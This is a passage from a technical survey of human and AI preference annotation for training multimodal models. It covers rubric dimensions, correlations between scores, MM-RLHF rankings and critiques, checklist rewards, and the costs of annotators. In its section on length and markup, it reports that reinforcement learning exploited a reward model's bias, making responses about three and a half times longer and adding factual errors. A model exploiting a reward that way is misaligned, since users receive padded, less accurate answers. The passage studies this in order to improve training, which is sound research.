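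Another drawback of free-form criteria is that developers can't average scores for "relevance" over a data set in which every pair has a different standard. They can, however, train a reward model to apply whichever standard it is given. Jin and colleagues made 69,000 training pairs for this purpose. For these pairs, GPT-4o rather than a person wrote a preference that would favour one of two existing responses, and three smaller models checked that the verdict fitted the preference. The pairs cover text, image understanding and image generation, but not audio or video.

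### When the response is a picture, a video or speech

M2-omni's dimensions describe written answers, but the model can also produce images. Guo and colleagues tested this with 50 conversations in which its replies mixed text and pictures. GPT-4o scored the replies on relevance, fluency and informativeness. The researchers left out format and added no criterion for how the pictures looked, so a reply with a relevant caption and a picture of a badly distorted hand could score well.

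M2-omni's design makes such a score especially hard to use. The language model writes a description, and a separate image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws the picture from it. The preference stage updates only the language model. If annotators rejected a reply because of the distorted hand, training could change the description but not the generator's ability to draw hands.

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rubric for conversations in which both sides can use text and images. Human annotators rated each turn on four dimensions and each whole conversation on five.

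| Level | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Single turn | Consistency between image and text; visual quality; coherence with the context; text quality |
| Whole conversation | Awareness of context; helpfulness and completeness; recognition of crucial steps; consistency between images and text; coherence of style |

Separating the first two dimensions from text quality is useful. Suppose a model explains how to tie a knot with clear instructions and a sharp photograph, but the photograph shows step four and sits next to the text of step two. The visual quality and text quality are both fine, and only the consistency between image and text is bad. The conversation-level dimensions cover faults that appear only when turns are compared. For example, a model may illustrate a children's story with a watercolour fox on one page and a photorealistic fox on the next.

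Video unfolds over time, and Ji and colleagues gave video tasks three extra dimensions: temporal consistency, content coherence and natural motion. A generated video of someone pouring tea might show a well-rendered cup in every frame, but the cup might change colour halfway through. Rule conformity also matters more in video than in most written answers, because the motion shown has to obey physical laws such as gravity.

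For speech, an annotator has to judge the delivery as well as the words. Guo and colleagues evaluated M2-omni's speech automatically, without a rubric, using the character error rate (the share of characters that a speech recognizer gets wrong when transcribing the audio) and the voice's similarity to a reference speaker. On a Chinese test set, the 9B model had an error rate of 6.36% and a similarity of 0.604, compared with 1.26% and 0.755 for human recordings. Neither metric measures whether the tone suits the content, as when a cheerful voice reads bad news, or whether the stress falls on the right word.

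A listener could penalize such faults under fluency, since M2-omni's definition includes naturalness and sounding human. But then one score would cover both the wording and the voice, and developers wouldn't know which to fix. The format criterion changes even more for speech, because a spoken answer can't contain a table, and reading out twelve bullet points would be a poor way to answer most questions. Good format in speech means a sensible order, pauses in the right places and few enough items to remember.

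### Whether the dimensions measure different things

The four scores from a four-dimension rubric may carry almost the same information. The largest set of figures on this comes from Apertus 1.5, where Xu and colleagues collected responses from 24 models to about 260,000 text prompts. Their AI judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Across 6,235,908 responses, the correlations between pairs of aspects ranged from 0.838 to 0.916, where 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the average of the four scores is close to a single measure of quality.

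The judge scored each aspect in a separate request, so it couldn't copy an earlier score from the same form. But there are other reasons to expect high correlations between the aspects. The 24 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, and the weakest presumably did badly on every aspect. The instructions also overlap, because correctness is part of the definition of helpfulness and affects the honesty score.

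Xu and colleagues addressed the first problem with a second data set, which had 60,829 text prompts and responses from a pool of 30 models. They subtracted the effects of the prompt and the model from each score:

adjusted score = score − average for this prompt − average for this model + overall average

All of these averages are for the same aspect. Suppose a response gets 4.5 for truthfulness. Truthfulness scores average 4.0 for responses to that prompt, 3.8 for the model's responses, and 3.5 overall. The adjusted score is 4.5 − 4.0 − 3.8 + 3.5 = 0.2, so the response is slightly more truthful than expected from that model on that prompt.

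The correlations in this second data set ranged from 0.749 to 0.849 before the adjustment and from 0.641 to 0.748 afterwards. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, which is between 41% and 56% for the adjusted scores. The aspects clearly overlap, but some of the remaining variation may be real differences between them, and some is noise.

Xu and colleagues judged it safe to use one aspect instead of four in a later stage of training, and they chose helpfulness. Their own tests on RM-Bench, a text-only benchmark of correct and incorrect responses, suggest some caution. In the hard split, where the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one, the judge picked the correct response 80.4% of the time when it scored truthfulness and only 67.9% when it scored helpfulness. In the easy split, where the correct response has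 the advantage in style, helpfulness did better, 88.5% to 82.2%.

The two aspects are therefore nearly interchangeable on most responses, but not when style and accuracy conflict, as in the workbench example. Xu and colleagues also changed the judge, which reduced the problem. A newer Qwen model that scored only helpfulness reached 80.9% on the hard split.

This doesn't show how strongly human ratings of the different dimensions correlate. People might separate the dimensions better than the judge did, particularly if they can check a response against a photograph. They might also do worse, because an annotator who fills in four scores on one form can let a good first impression raise all of them, which psychologists call the halo effect. Xu and colleagues also scored different aspects, which didn't include fluency or format.

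In people's judgments of conversations with text and images, Chen and colleagues found that image-text consistency and visual quality correlated as highly as 0.81. They suggest that people need to see an image clearly before they can judge whether it fits the text. A halo effect could also explain the correlation, as could image generators that tend to fail at both together. But 0.81 was the top of the range they highlight for these dimensions, so it doesn't show that their whole rubric measures one thing.

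To test whether its dimensions are distinct, a project needs responses that are good on one and bad on another. Annotators could score the workbench response with the drill and the same response without it. Only the faithfulness score should change much. If the fluency and format scores also fall, the annotators are repeating a general impression across the dimensions instead of judging each one separately.

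### How richness and format turn into length and markup

Annotators may have good reasons to prefer longer responses, which often contain more relevant information. But training can turn this mild preference into a strong tendency for the model to write long responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected human preferences on more than 40,000 text-only tasks. The preferred responses were longer on average by 8.7% on general tasks, 10.6% on science and mathematics, 19.4% on code and 3.6% on tasks in languages other than English. They also had more headings, bold text and list items.

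Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the three English subsets and another on the multilingual subset, then used each to train a version of Llama 3.3 with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average number of characters and headings per response on three sets of test prompts.

| Model | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,828 characters, 0.7 headings | 3,020 characters, 0.6 headings | 3,790 characters, 0.6 headings |
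| With the English reward model | 6,920 characters, 6.6 headings | 10,203 characters, 9.0 headings | 13,133 characters, 9.7 headings |
| With the multilingual reward model | 1,830 characters, 1.0 headings | 2,946 characters, 1.3 headings | 3,607 characters, 1.0 headings |

The length difference in the data was 9 to 19%, but responses became about three and a half times as long after training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the English reward model had learned to favor longer responses and that reinforcement learning exploited this. The language model keeps writing new responses during training, and these can become much longer than any the annotators compared.

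Tests of the reward models support this explanation. When a concise correct response competed with a concise incorrect one, the English reward model preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. The figure fell to 59.8% when the incorrect response was verbose, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when it also had markup. For the multilingual reward model, the same changes lowered the figure from 84.7% to 78.3% and then 76.7%.

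The comparison between the two reward models doesn't isolate the cause, because the English and multilingual subsets came from different annotation companies and contained different kinds of tasks. The gap in headings between preferred and rejected responses was largest in the multilingual data, yet the model trained with it added few headings. Wang and colleagues' annotators also gave an overall preference, without separate scores for richness and format. The experiment therefore shows how training can amplify a preference for long responses, whatever its source. A rubric like M2-omni's, with two of its four dimensions devoted to richness and format, seems likely to encourage that preference.

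DPO on a fixed data set gives a model less opportunity to exploit a reward, but it can still change response length considerably. In one of Xu and colleagues' text-only experiments with the 70B version of Apertus 1.5, DPO on stored responses from other models raised the average response from 253 to 501 tokens. With DPO on the model's own new responses, the average was 231, so preference training doesn't always make responses longer. The team wanted longer responses because an earlier stage of reinforcement learning had made them too short.

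Users may well want the extra detail. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The original model supplied a tune and a short explanation. After training with the English reward model, the response also included an introduction to the notation, a list of software and five tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that a beginner would find this useful, and that on a screen it is easier to skip a section than to ask a follow-up question. They acknowledge that not everyone would benefit, and suggest that many of their general annotators may have been beginners. The longer responses also scored higher on the three benchmarks, though AI judges gave those scores.

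This is a reasonable defence of correct detail, but the longer response about the folk tune adds mistakes. It describes the apostrophe as raising a note by a semitone, when in ABC notation it raises the note by an octave, and it calls a half note a whole note. Beginners are the readers least likely to notice these errors. Image descriptions carry the same risk, since each additional object mentioned may not be in the image. The argument about skipping also works only for text on a screen, because someone listening to a spoken answer has to interrupt it or wait for it to finish.

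## From several dimensions to one verdict: rankings, ties, reasons and corrections

An annotator who scores two responses on several rubric dimensions may find that each response is better on some of them. In the workbench example, the short description was more faithful, while the long one was richer and better laid out. The DPO loss needs one chosen and one rejected response, so someone has to combine the separate judgments into an overall verdict.

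### How often the dimensions disagree

In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had people judge pairs of responses to image prompts on one criterion at a time. The five criteria for open-ended prompts were completeness, use of visual detail, factuality, creativity and clarity. Reasoning problems had a different set of five, including logic and conciseness. Three annotators judged each pair, and the team kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called it a tie.

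One prompt is a request to retell a comic panel for blind listeners without mentioning the labels that name the characters. One response conveys the conversation and leaves out the labels. The other describes more of the picture but mentions the labels and gets the shirt colours wrong. The annotators preferred the first for completeness and factuality, and the second for visual detail.

At least two criteria had opposite winners on 315 of the 425 prompts (74%). This rate is higher than in ordinary data because Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs on which three AI judges agreed about overall quality, then favoured pairs with conflicts in their final selection. On open-ended prompts, factuality conflicted most often with completeness and with creativity, which makes sense because a response that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong.

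*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary data. It combines seven existing preference data sets for models that read images, with about 414,000 pairs. For each prompt, AI judges picked the three most relevant of 21 dimensions, compared the responses on those three and gave an overall verdict. All three dimensions matched the verdict in 64.3% of pairs, two matched in 26.1%, and one or none in 9.5%.

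So at least one dimension did not match in over a third of the pairs. Many of these mismatches are probably ties rather than contradictions, because the judges often saw no difference on a given dimension. But the judges gave their separate judgments and overall verdict in the same answer, which may have made them look more consistent than they were. Most of the dimensions are skills, such as locating or counting objects, so the figures may not apply to qualities like fluency and format.

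### Ways of reaching a verdict

The simplest method is to let annotators weigh the dimensions as they see fit, and M2-omni's annotators probably worked this way. It lets annotators adapt their judgment to the prompt. For example, mentioning a drill that isn't in the photo matters much more in an inventory for an insurance claim than in a caption for a family album. But if two annotators disagree because one cares more about faithfulness, the data won't show that reason.

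Developers can instead weight the scores and add them up. In the version of the workbench example with a separate faithfulness score, the short response wins by 1 point when all weights are equal but loses by 1 if richness and format count double. The annotators' scores are the same in both cases, so the developers' choice of weights determines the winner.

Fixed weights are unlikely to suit every prompt, so Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to choose weights for each one. The model predicts from the prompt alone which of the 21 dimensions matter, keeps the top three and assigns each a weight. It then scores the response on those three and adds up the weighted scores. In a test with image prompts, this model matched the preference labels 70.8% of the time, against 64.6% for a model that learned only a single score. The same model trained without preference labels for the separate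 dimensions reached 68.7%, so the dimension labels, which came from AI judges, account for only about two of the six points gained.

A third option is an order of priorities. Wang and colleagues gave one to the people who annotated HelpSteer3-Preference, their text-only data set:

1. overall helpfulness
2. correctness and completeness
3. coherence and clarity
4. length
5. complexity of the language

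Annotators could use length and complexity to decide the verdict only when the responses tied on every higher-ranked dimension. If they still saw a tie, they had to give a slight preference to the shorter response. When judging correctness, they had to give more weight to the harm errors did than to the number of errors. In the guidelines' example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. A response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England with the right date and city.

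The first criterion in this order, "overall helpfulness", already includes all the other qualities, so annotators presumably settled most trade-offs there by their own judgment rather than by following the order. The rule also didn't stop them from considering length. Words about length or detail, such as "concise" and "thorough", appear in 31% of their written justifications, though some may refer to completeness, which the guidelines accept as a reason.

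Wang and colleagues also asked annotators how strong each preference was, and linked the answer to helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. A gap of at most 1 point means "slightly better", 1 to 2 points "better" and 2 or more "much better". Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, and the team averaged the three answers closest to one another. If the average rounded to 0, as it does for −1, −1 and 1, the team excluded the pair from reward-model training. They dropped a pair altogether if the three answers spanned more than 2 points or if any annotator had marked both responses as invalid.

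A graded answer lets an annotator record a narrow win. However, "slightly better" can mean that two responses were nearly equal on every dimension, or that each was much better on a different one. Only separate labels for each dimension can distinguish these cases, and collecting them takes a lot of time. Xiong and colleagues needed 289 hours of human work to produce 1,425 labels that passed their checks, or about 12 minutes per label. Developers who train on such labels also have to either combine them or train on each dimension separately.

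Xiong and colleagues used their human judgments on each criterion to test AI judges. For open-ended responses, the best of 25 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with people on 70% of individual judgments but got every criterion right on only 33% of prompts. The lower figure largely follows from the higher one, because with three or four criteria per prompt and independent errors, a judge that is right 70% of the time would get everything right on about 30% of prompts.

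### MM-RLHF: ten million samples and 120,000 pairs

*MM-RLHF*, from February 2025, describes a large data set of human preferences about responses to images and video. The team started with more than 10 million image questions, plus video questions and a smaller set of safety prompts. About 84% of the image questions called for short answers. The team changed the mix to 40% long-answer, 50% short-answer and 10% multiple-choice. They also sorted the images into 100 groups by similarity and sampled from every group, so that common kinds of image wouldn't dominate.

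This left 29,997 prompts, of which 23,763 were about images, 4,235 about video and 1,999 about safety. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B answered the image and safety prompts. GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-Video-72B answered the video prompts. All were outside models, since the models the team later trained were much smaller.

Human annotators scored every response on three scales with five levels each.

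| Dimension | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Major errors, or objects that don't exist | Exceptionally precise, with useful extra details |
| Helpfulness | Irrelevant to the request | Rich insights that greatly help the user |
| Ethics | Severely inappropriate content | Safe, fair and respectful of privacy |

The top level for faithfulness includes a requirement that belongs to richness. A short description without mistakes is "accurate", but only one with useful extra details can be "highly accurate". An annotator who follows the guidelines may therefore score the longer of two error-free responses higher for faithfulness.

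Annotators also wrote a brief reason for each score. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt and explained the ranking. The guidelines call for annotators to consider every dimension when ranking, but set no weights or priorities, so annotators used their own judgment to combine the dimensions.

A ranking of K responses contains up to K(K−1)/2 preference pairs. The 25,762 image and safety prompts, with four responses each, could have produced 154,572 pairs, and the video prompts, with three each, could have produced 12,705, or 167,277 in total. The team reports more than 120,000, about 72% of that maximum. Ties probably explain most of the difference, because the team used only pairs with different ranks.

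Ranking saves effort because an annotator reads only four responses to produce six pairs. But one mistake can make several pairs wrong. If an annotator overlooks a hallucination and ranks a response first when it should be last, three of the six pairs are wrong.

### Ties and artificial responses

Wang and colleagues left ties and pairs of invalid responses out of their training data. In *MM-RLHF*, annotators instead wrote new responses to break ties. When all the responses were equally bad, they wrote a correct answer to serve as the chosen response. When the responses were equally good, they made a worse version to serve as the rejected one, by inserting errors into a long response or giving a wrong option for a multiple-choice question.

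Written answers keep difficult prompts in the data. If no model can solve a problem, discarding the tie removes that problem from the dataset. Written answers also help with faulty questions. In one of the team's examples, a multiple-choice question didn't fit its options, and the annotator rejected every model's answer and wrote a better one.

However, a person then writes the chosen response and models write the rejected ones, so they will differ in more than correctness. If people write shorter and plainer answers, DPO will also favour those features. A model may also learn to state things it can't see. Suppose a street sign is so small in a photograph that every model misreads it, and an annotator zooms in and writes down the name. Training makes that name more likely. But the team kept the image encoder frozen, so training couldn't change what the encoder extracts from the picture. If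 the encoder lost the sign's letters, training would mainly teach the language model to name a street confidently.

A different weakness of inserted errors is that they may not resemble the errors models make. Changing a red car to a blue one, for example, teaches little to a model that usually errs by adding plausible objects. Inserted errors are still a good way to teach faithfulness separately from style, because the two responses share their length, layout and most of their words, so the error is almost the only thing that training can pick up. The team doesn't report how many pairs contain artificial responses, or how training went without them, so their effect is unknown.

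### What the written reasons added

The *MM-RLHF* team used the written reasons to train a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The model first writes a critique of a response, then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. Its training loss has two parts:

L = L_critique − log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻))

L_critique is the next-token loss for writing the critiques. The second part is the usual reward-model loss, except that each score also depends on a critique, c⁺ for the chosen response and c⁻ for the rejected one. These critiques come from the annotators' reasons during training, but the model must write its own when it is in use.

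The annotators' reasons were accurate but short, so the team had GPT-4o expand them, with instructions not to add anything speculative. The team then compared several versions of the reward model on 170 held-out pairs.

| Version | Share of pairs ranked correctly | Share of prompts with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Trained on the human reasons | 0.79 | 0.57 |
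| Trained on the expanded reasons | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| The same, with human reasons supplied at test time | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The 0.50 in the first row, for the version without critiques, is doubtful. The team also gives scores for five categories of prompt. In the other three rows, these scores match the overall figure if the test had 46 prompts, with six on safety and ten in each of the other categories. The same calculation for the first row gives 26 prompts out of 46, or 0.57, which equals the result with the unexpanded human reasons. If the category scores are right, the reasons improved this measure only after GPT-4o had expanded them, and then by five prompts, which is too few to be confident about.

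The reward model could not reach 0.87 in practice, because a person would first have to write a reason for every response. A reason such as "mentions an object that isn't there" also contains most of the verdict. The figure does suggest that the model can score responses well when given good critiques, and that its own critiques limit its performance. Safety was an exception, since even with human reasons the model ranked every pair correctly on only one of the six safety prompts.

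### Weighting the pairs

The *MM-RLHF* team trained on every pair with different ranks, including neighbours in the ranking that were hard to tell apart. To give clearer pairs more influence, it replaced DPO's fixed β with one that depends on the reward model:

β(δ) = β₀(1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ)))

Here δ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The starting value β₀ was 0.1. w sets how far β can rise, and k sets how quickly it rises. The team recommends 0.5 for both. For a pair with δ = 2, e^(−kδ) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.368, so β ≈ 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.368)) ≈ 0.132.

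| δ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.143 | 0.150 |

The team keeps β between these two extremes, so no pair gets less than the ordinary weight, even if the reward model disagrees with the annotator.

A larger β usually holds a model closer to the reference policy, but it also makes the first DPO updates larger. The size of an update is proportional to β × σ(−margin). At the start, when the margin is 0, a clearer pair with δ = 2 gets an update 32% larger than a pair with δ = 0. Its margin also grows faster, which shrinks its later updates. Once training has moved the log-probabilities of the two responses about 11 nats further apart, the pair with the larger β gets the smaller update.

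Earlier methods for text-only models set β from the score that DPO implies for each response. The team found that this didn't work for its multimodal models, because their scores didn't reliably identify which pairs were clear. The team's separate reward model does this better, but it was trained on the same annotations. If the annotators tended to prefer long answers, the weighting could strengthen that preference.

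### What training on the pairs achieved

The team trained three small models. These are some of the results for the largest, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Higher is better unless the table notes otherwise.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about images (LLaVA-Wild) | 90.70 | 97.90 |
| Win rate against another model (WildVision) | 15.20 | 37.20 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 62.30 | 69.30 |
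| Conversation about video (VideoChatGPT) | 2.87 | 3.22 |
| Average rate of unsafe behaviour (lower is better) | 40.2 | 13.9 |
| Hallucination test, average score (MMHal) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| Hallucination test, share of responses with a hallucination (lower is better) | 38.54 | 38.54 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 81.41 | 81.22 |
| Questions about everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 66.41 | 65.75 |
| High-resolution images (MME-RealWorld, English) | 48.36 | 46.95 |

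Conversation and safety improved most. Scores on most tests with a single correct answer changed by less than a point or two, with the clear exception of reading text in images. The team thinks scores on the high-resolution tests didn't improve because its data contained few high-resolution images.

The average score on MMHal rose a lot, but the share of responses containing a hallucination did not change. Scores on two other hallucination tests improved slightly, so the model may have become a little more faithful, but most of the gain on MMHal probably came from more informative answers. GPT-4o graded every test that needed an AI judge. It had also written a quarter or more of the original responses and expanded the annotators' reasons, so the conversation scores may partly reflect its preferences.

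Unsafe behaviour fell by about two thirds in the 7-billion-parameter model but by less than a third in each of the two smaller ones, so the paper's claim that it fell by at least half holds only for the larger model. That model also got worse on two of the eleven safety tests. Its accuracy at identifying risks fell from 82% to 76%, and it became slightly easier to mislead with images that an attacker had altered to make it describe something else.

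### Correcting a response instead of choosing one

A ranking doesn't show where a response went wrong, but annotators can show this by correcting the response. RLHF-V, a 2024 data set for models that read images, consists of human corrections to individual segments of responses. *Learning What Matters*, by Chen and colleagues, credits RLHF-V with showing that such corrections fix small visual errors more efficiently than overall rankings do.

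The DPO loss helps explain why. Suppose an annotator deletes the mention of the cordless drill from the long description of the workbench and changes nothing else. The corrected version becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Each token's probability depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, so everything before the deletion contributes equally to both responses and cancels out of the margin. The words after the deletion are the same but follow slightly different text, so they mostly cancel too, leaving a margin that depends largely on the words about the drill.

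The annotator also no longer has to weigh faithfulness against richness, because the corrected response keeps nearly all the detail and layout of the original. Correcting a response is the reverse of inserting an error into a good one, with the advantage that a model really made the mistake. But corrections take more work than choosing between responses, and they require the annotator to know the right content. They also work poorly for faults that run through a whole response, such as bad structure or a misunderstanding of the question.

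Meta combined the two methods for the image-reading versions of Llama 3, described in 2024. Annotators graded how much better one response was than the other, and could also edit the better one. If the edited version counts as the best of the three, one comparison yields three preference pairs. Because editing was optional, annotators could save it for responses that were worth the time, which are not necessarily those with the most serious errors, since a small slip is much easier to fix than a badly misread chart.

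### Rubrics for each prompt

Most of these methods apply the same few dimensions to every prompt. A checklist written for each prompt can be much more specific, and models can now write them in large numbers. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) made 300,000 checklists for image prompts. They chose prompts on which four models disagreed, then had stronger models draft the criteria. Each criterion has a reference answer, a label of essential or additional, and a weight from 1 (a helpful extra) to 3 (something a response must get right). An AI judge gives a response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted sum is the response's score.

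This is how such a checklist might look for the workbench, with invented criteria and marks.

| Criterion | Type and weight | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hammer | Essential, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the handsaw | Essential, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the tape measure | Essential, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Names no tool that isn't there | Essential, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains what the tools are for | Additional, 1 | 0 | 1 |
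| Weighted total | | 12 | 10 |

A preference pair requires more than a higher total. The chosen response must get full marks on its essential criteria, allowing at most one partial mark. The rejected response must fail an essential criterion or get partial marks on two. The totals must also differ by a minimum amount. Essential criteria therefore take priority, and the weights settle the rest. Here the short response wins, and the long one could not have won by explaining more.

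That result depends on the fourth criterion. Without it, the long response would score 10 and the short one 9. Neither would have failed an essential criterion, so the rules would produce no pair and the model being trained would learn nothing about the drill. A model drafting a checklist from a picture can easily list what a response should mention, but it is hard to foresee what a response might invent.

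Yu and colleagues used their checklists to select pairs of responses from Qwen3-VL-30B, the model they were training. Its average score on three image benchmarks rose from 81.14 to 82.69. When they selected pairs by the outcome alone, the average fell to 75.82. On their own broader test, the checklist method raised a model's score from 59.48 to 61.01. No person chose between responses, although the checklists drew on human answers where the team trusted them.

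*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which concerns models that generate or edit images, keeps human choices as the starting point. Given a pair that a person has already judged, a model drafts five rubrics, specific to that prompt, that could explain the choice. A second step tests whether each rubric leads to the person's verdict, and the researchers discard those that still fail after revision. A language model then merges the rest into one rubric, which the AI judge uses for every prompt of that task type.

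The rubrics raised AI judges' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. The smallest gain was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on pairs of generated images, where agreement rose from 76.6% to 78.3%. The rubrics also made judges less sensitive to the order of the two images. Without a rubric, reversing the order changed the judges' results by 30 to 35 points. With rubrics that a model wrote without seeing human choices, the change was still 28 to 32 points, but with rubrics based on a small number of human choices, it was about 10.

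A rubric that reproduces someone's verdict may still miss the reason for it. If a person picked an image because the hands looked right, and that image also had warmer light, a rubric about lighting would still predict that choice. Merging rubrics from many pairs should remove some of these accidental matches, but not if warm light and good hands usually come from the same image generator. An annotator who writes reasons, as in *MM-RLHF*, can state that the hands decided the choice.

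## Who does the annotating: crowd workers, trained staff, experts, users and AI judges

A crowd worker, a trained employee, a specialist and the person who asked the question can disagree about which of two responses is better. They notice different things and cost very different amounts. They may also be judging different things, because developers use the word "preference" for two kinds of judgment.

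### Applying a rubric and stating a preference

Some projects ask annotators to apply the developer's standards, while others ask which response they personally prefer. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a birthday cake and asks for a caption. One response is a plain sentence, and the other is chatty and full of correct details about the icing. An annotator who finds the chatty one tiresome should still choose it if the rubric rewards richness, but she should choose the plain one if the developers want her own opinion.

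When two people disagree while applying the same rubric, one of them may have made a mistake, or the rubric may be unclear. When they disagree about their own preferences, both can be right. A majority vote therefore removes errors from rubric-based data, but it discards minority tastes when the data records personal preferences.

Developers don't always make clear which job they want annotators to do. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) points out that Anthropic largely let the crowd workers for an early text-only data set use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI chose the labelers for InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, so their choices should be closer to what the researchers would have picked.

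### Crowd workers and their own opinions

Crowd workers do short tasks through an online platform, so developers can recruit many quickly. But a large data set may represent few people. Anthropic's HH (for "helpful and harmless"), a text-only data set, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 each.

That count comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, in which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) set out to record a wider range of opinions. Their data set, Community Alignment, is also text-only and has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value. For each prompt, they picked one of four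 responses. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how opinions divide.

Preferences have no correct answer, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether annotators were paying attention. In one kind of test, a prompt asked for a school science essay, but only one response was an essay, while the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. During training, 9.4% of tasks were tests like this, and anyone who failed two was disqualified. Auditors also read samples of the annotators' written explanations, looking for vague answers, pasted text and signs of AI use. The project removed more than 350 people for repeated failures, equal to about a tenth of the number who contributed to the data set.

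These checks don't make the remaining annotators representative. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their explanations in English even if they judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, so people who speak no English are missing. The full sample also differed significantly from the demographic mix the team had asked for, although a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

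The available responses also limit what annotators can express. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred a chatbot to express, such as reliance on tradition or on individual choice. But when the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%. An annotator with traditional views who sees four secular responses still has to pick one, and the data will record it as her preference.

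### Trained staff

Trained annotators work on one project for longer, under guidelines and supervision. *MM-RLHF*, a large data set of human rankings for images and video, used more than 50 annotators and eight experts in multimodal research over two months. The experts periodically checked samples, discussed them with the annotators and had poor work redone.

An annotator took more than 8 minutes on average (an appendix gives 6) to answer a long question about an image, which meant studying the image, then scoring, ranking and commenting on four responses. That leaves about two minutes per response, which is not much time to assess a detailed description of a busy photograph. At 8 minutes each, the 9,575 long image questions would have taken nearly 1,300 hours.

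Staff who see hundreds of examples under the same guidelines can learn to spot errors that a newcomer would miss, such as a mention of a plausible object that isn't in the picture. They also learn what their supervisors want. If an expert returns a ranking because it gives too little weight to detail, the annotator will probably weigh detail more heavily next time. The data therefore reflect the developers' standards as the experts interpreted them, and little of what the 50 annotators personally liked.

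### Specialists

Some errors are visible only to people who know the subject. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests how well reward models and AI judges choose between responses to image prompts. It includes college-level questions in 30 subjects, and the team hired experts in each of them and in mathematics through the annotation company Surge AI, at $250 an hour.

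For these questions, the team sampled ten responses from one model and looked for one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. Three experts then checked the reasoning behind each right answer, and the team discarded 40% of the examples because that reasoning was flawed. A program that compared only final answers would have accepted all of the discarded examples, and an annotator without the relevant training might have too.

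Expert annotators didn't always agree. In pilot tests, some objected to details they couldn't verify from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the team told them to focus on major errors and omissions, unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

Yasunaga and colleagues used people only where they had no reliable answer key. By their category counts, 2,421 of the benchmark's 5,211 items rely on human judgments, and the rest use existing labels or automatic checks. Limiting human annotation this way saves enough money to matter at these rates. The *MM-RLHF* team doesn't report what it paid, but here is what its long image questions would cost at the other two projects' hourly rates, assuming one annotator spends 8 minutes on each.

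| Hourly rate | Cost per question | Cost of all 9,575 questions |
|---|---|---|
| $28 (lowest in Community Alignment) | $3.73 | about $36,000 |
| $90 (highest in Community Alignment) | $12.00 | about $115,000 |
| $250 (Multimodal RewardBench) | $33.33 | about $319,000 |

Three annotators per question, as in Multimodal RewardBench, would triple these figures.

### Users

Users annotate for free when a chatbot occasionally shows them two responses and asks which is better. They know what they meant by the question, and they may also know things that an image doesn't show clearly, such as which switch in a photo of their fuse box controls the kitchen. But someone who photographs a mushroom to find out whether it is edible can't tell which of two confident answers is right.

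Users also have no reason to choose carefully. Developers can't easily test them, because they write their own prompts and rarely answer the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect careless users without reading any of the responses. The two responses come from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. A careful user should pick A more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time:

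P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention). If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick A about 37 times in 50 comparisons and a random clicker about 25 times. The clicker's count typically varies by 3 or 4, so 50 comparisons are usually enough to tell the two apart.

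Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness, η, with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It estimates η from the user's choices and a current guess about how attentiveness varies among users, then revises that guess. Developers can then train on choices from only the most attentive users.

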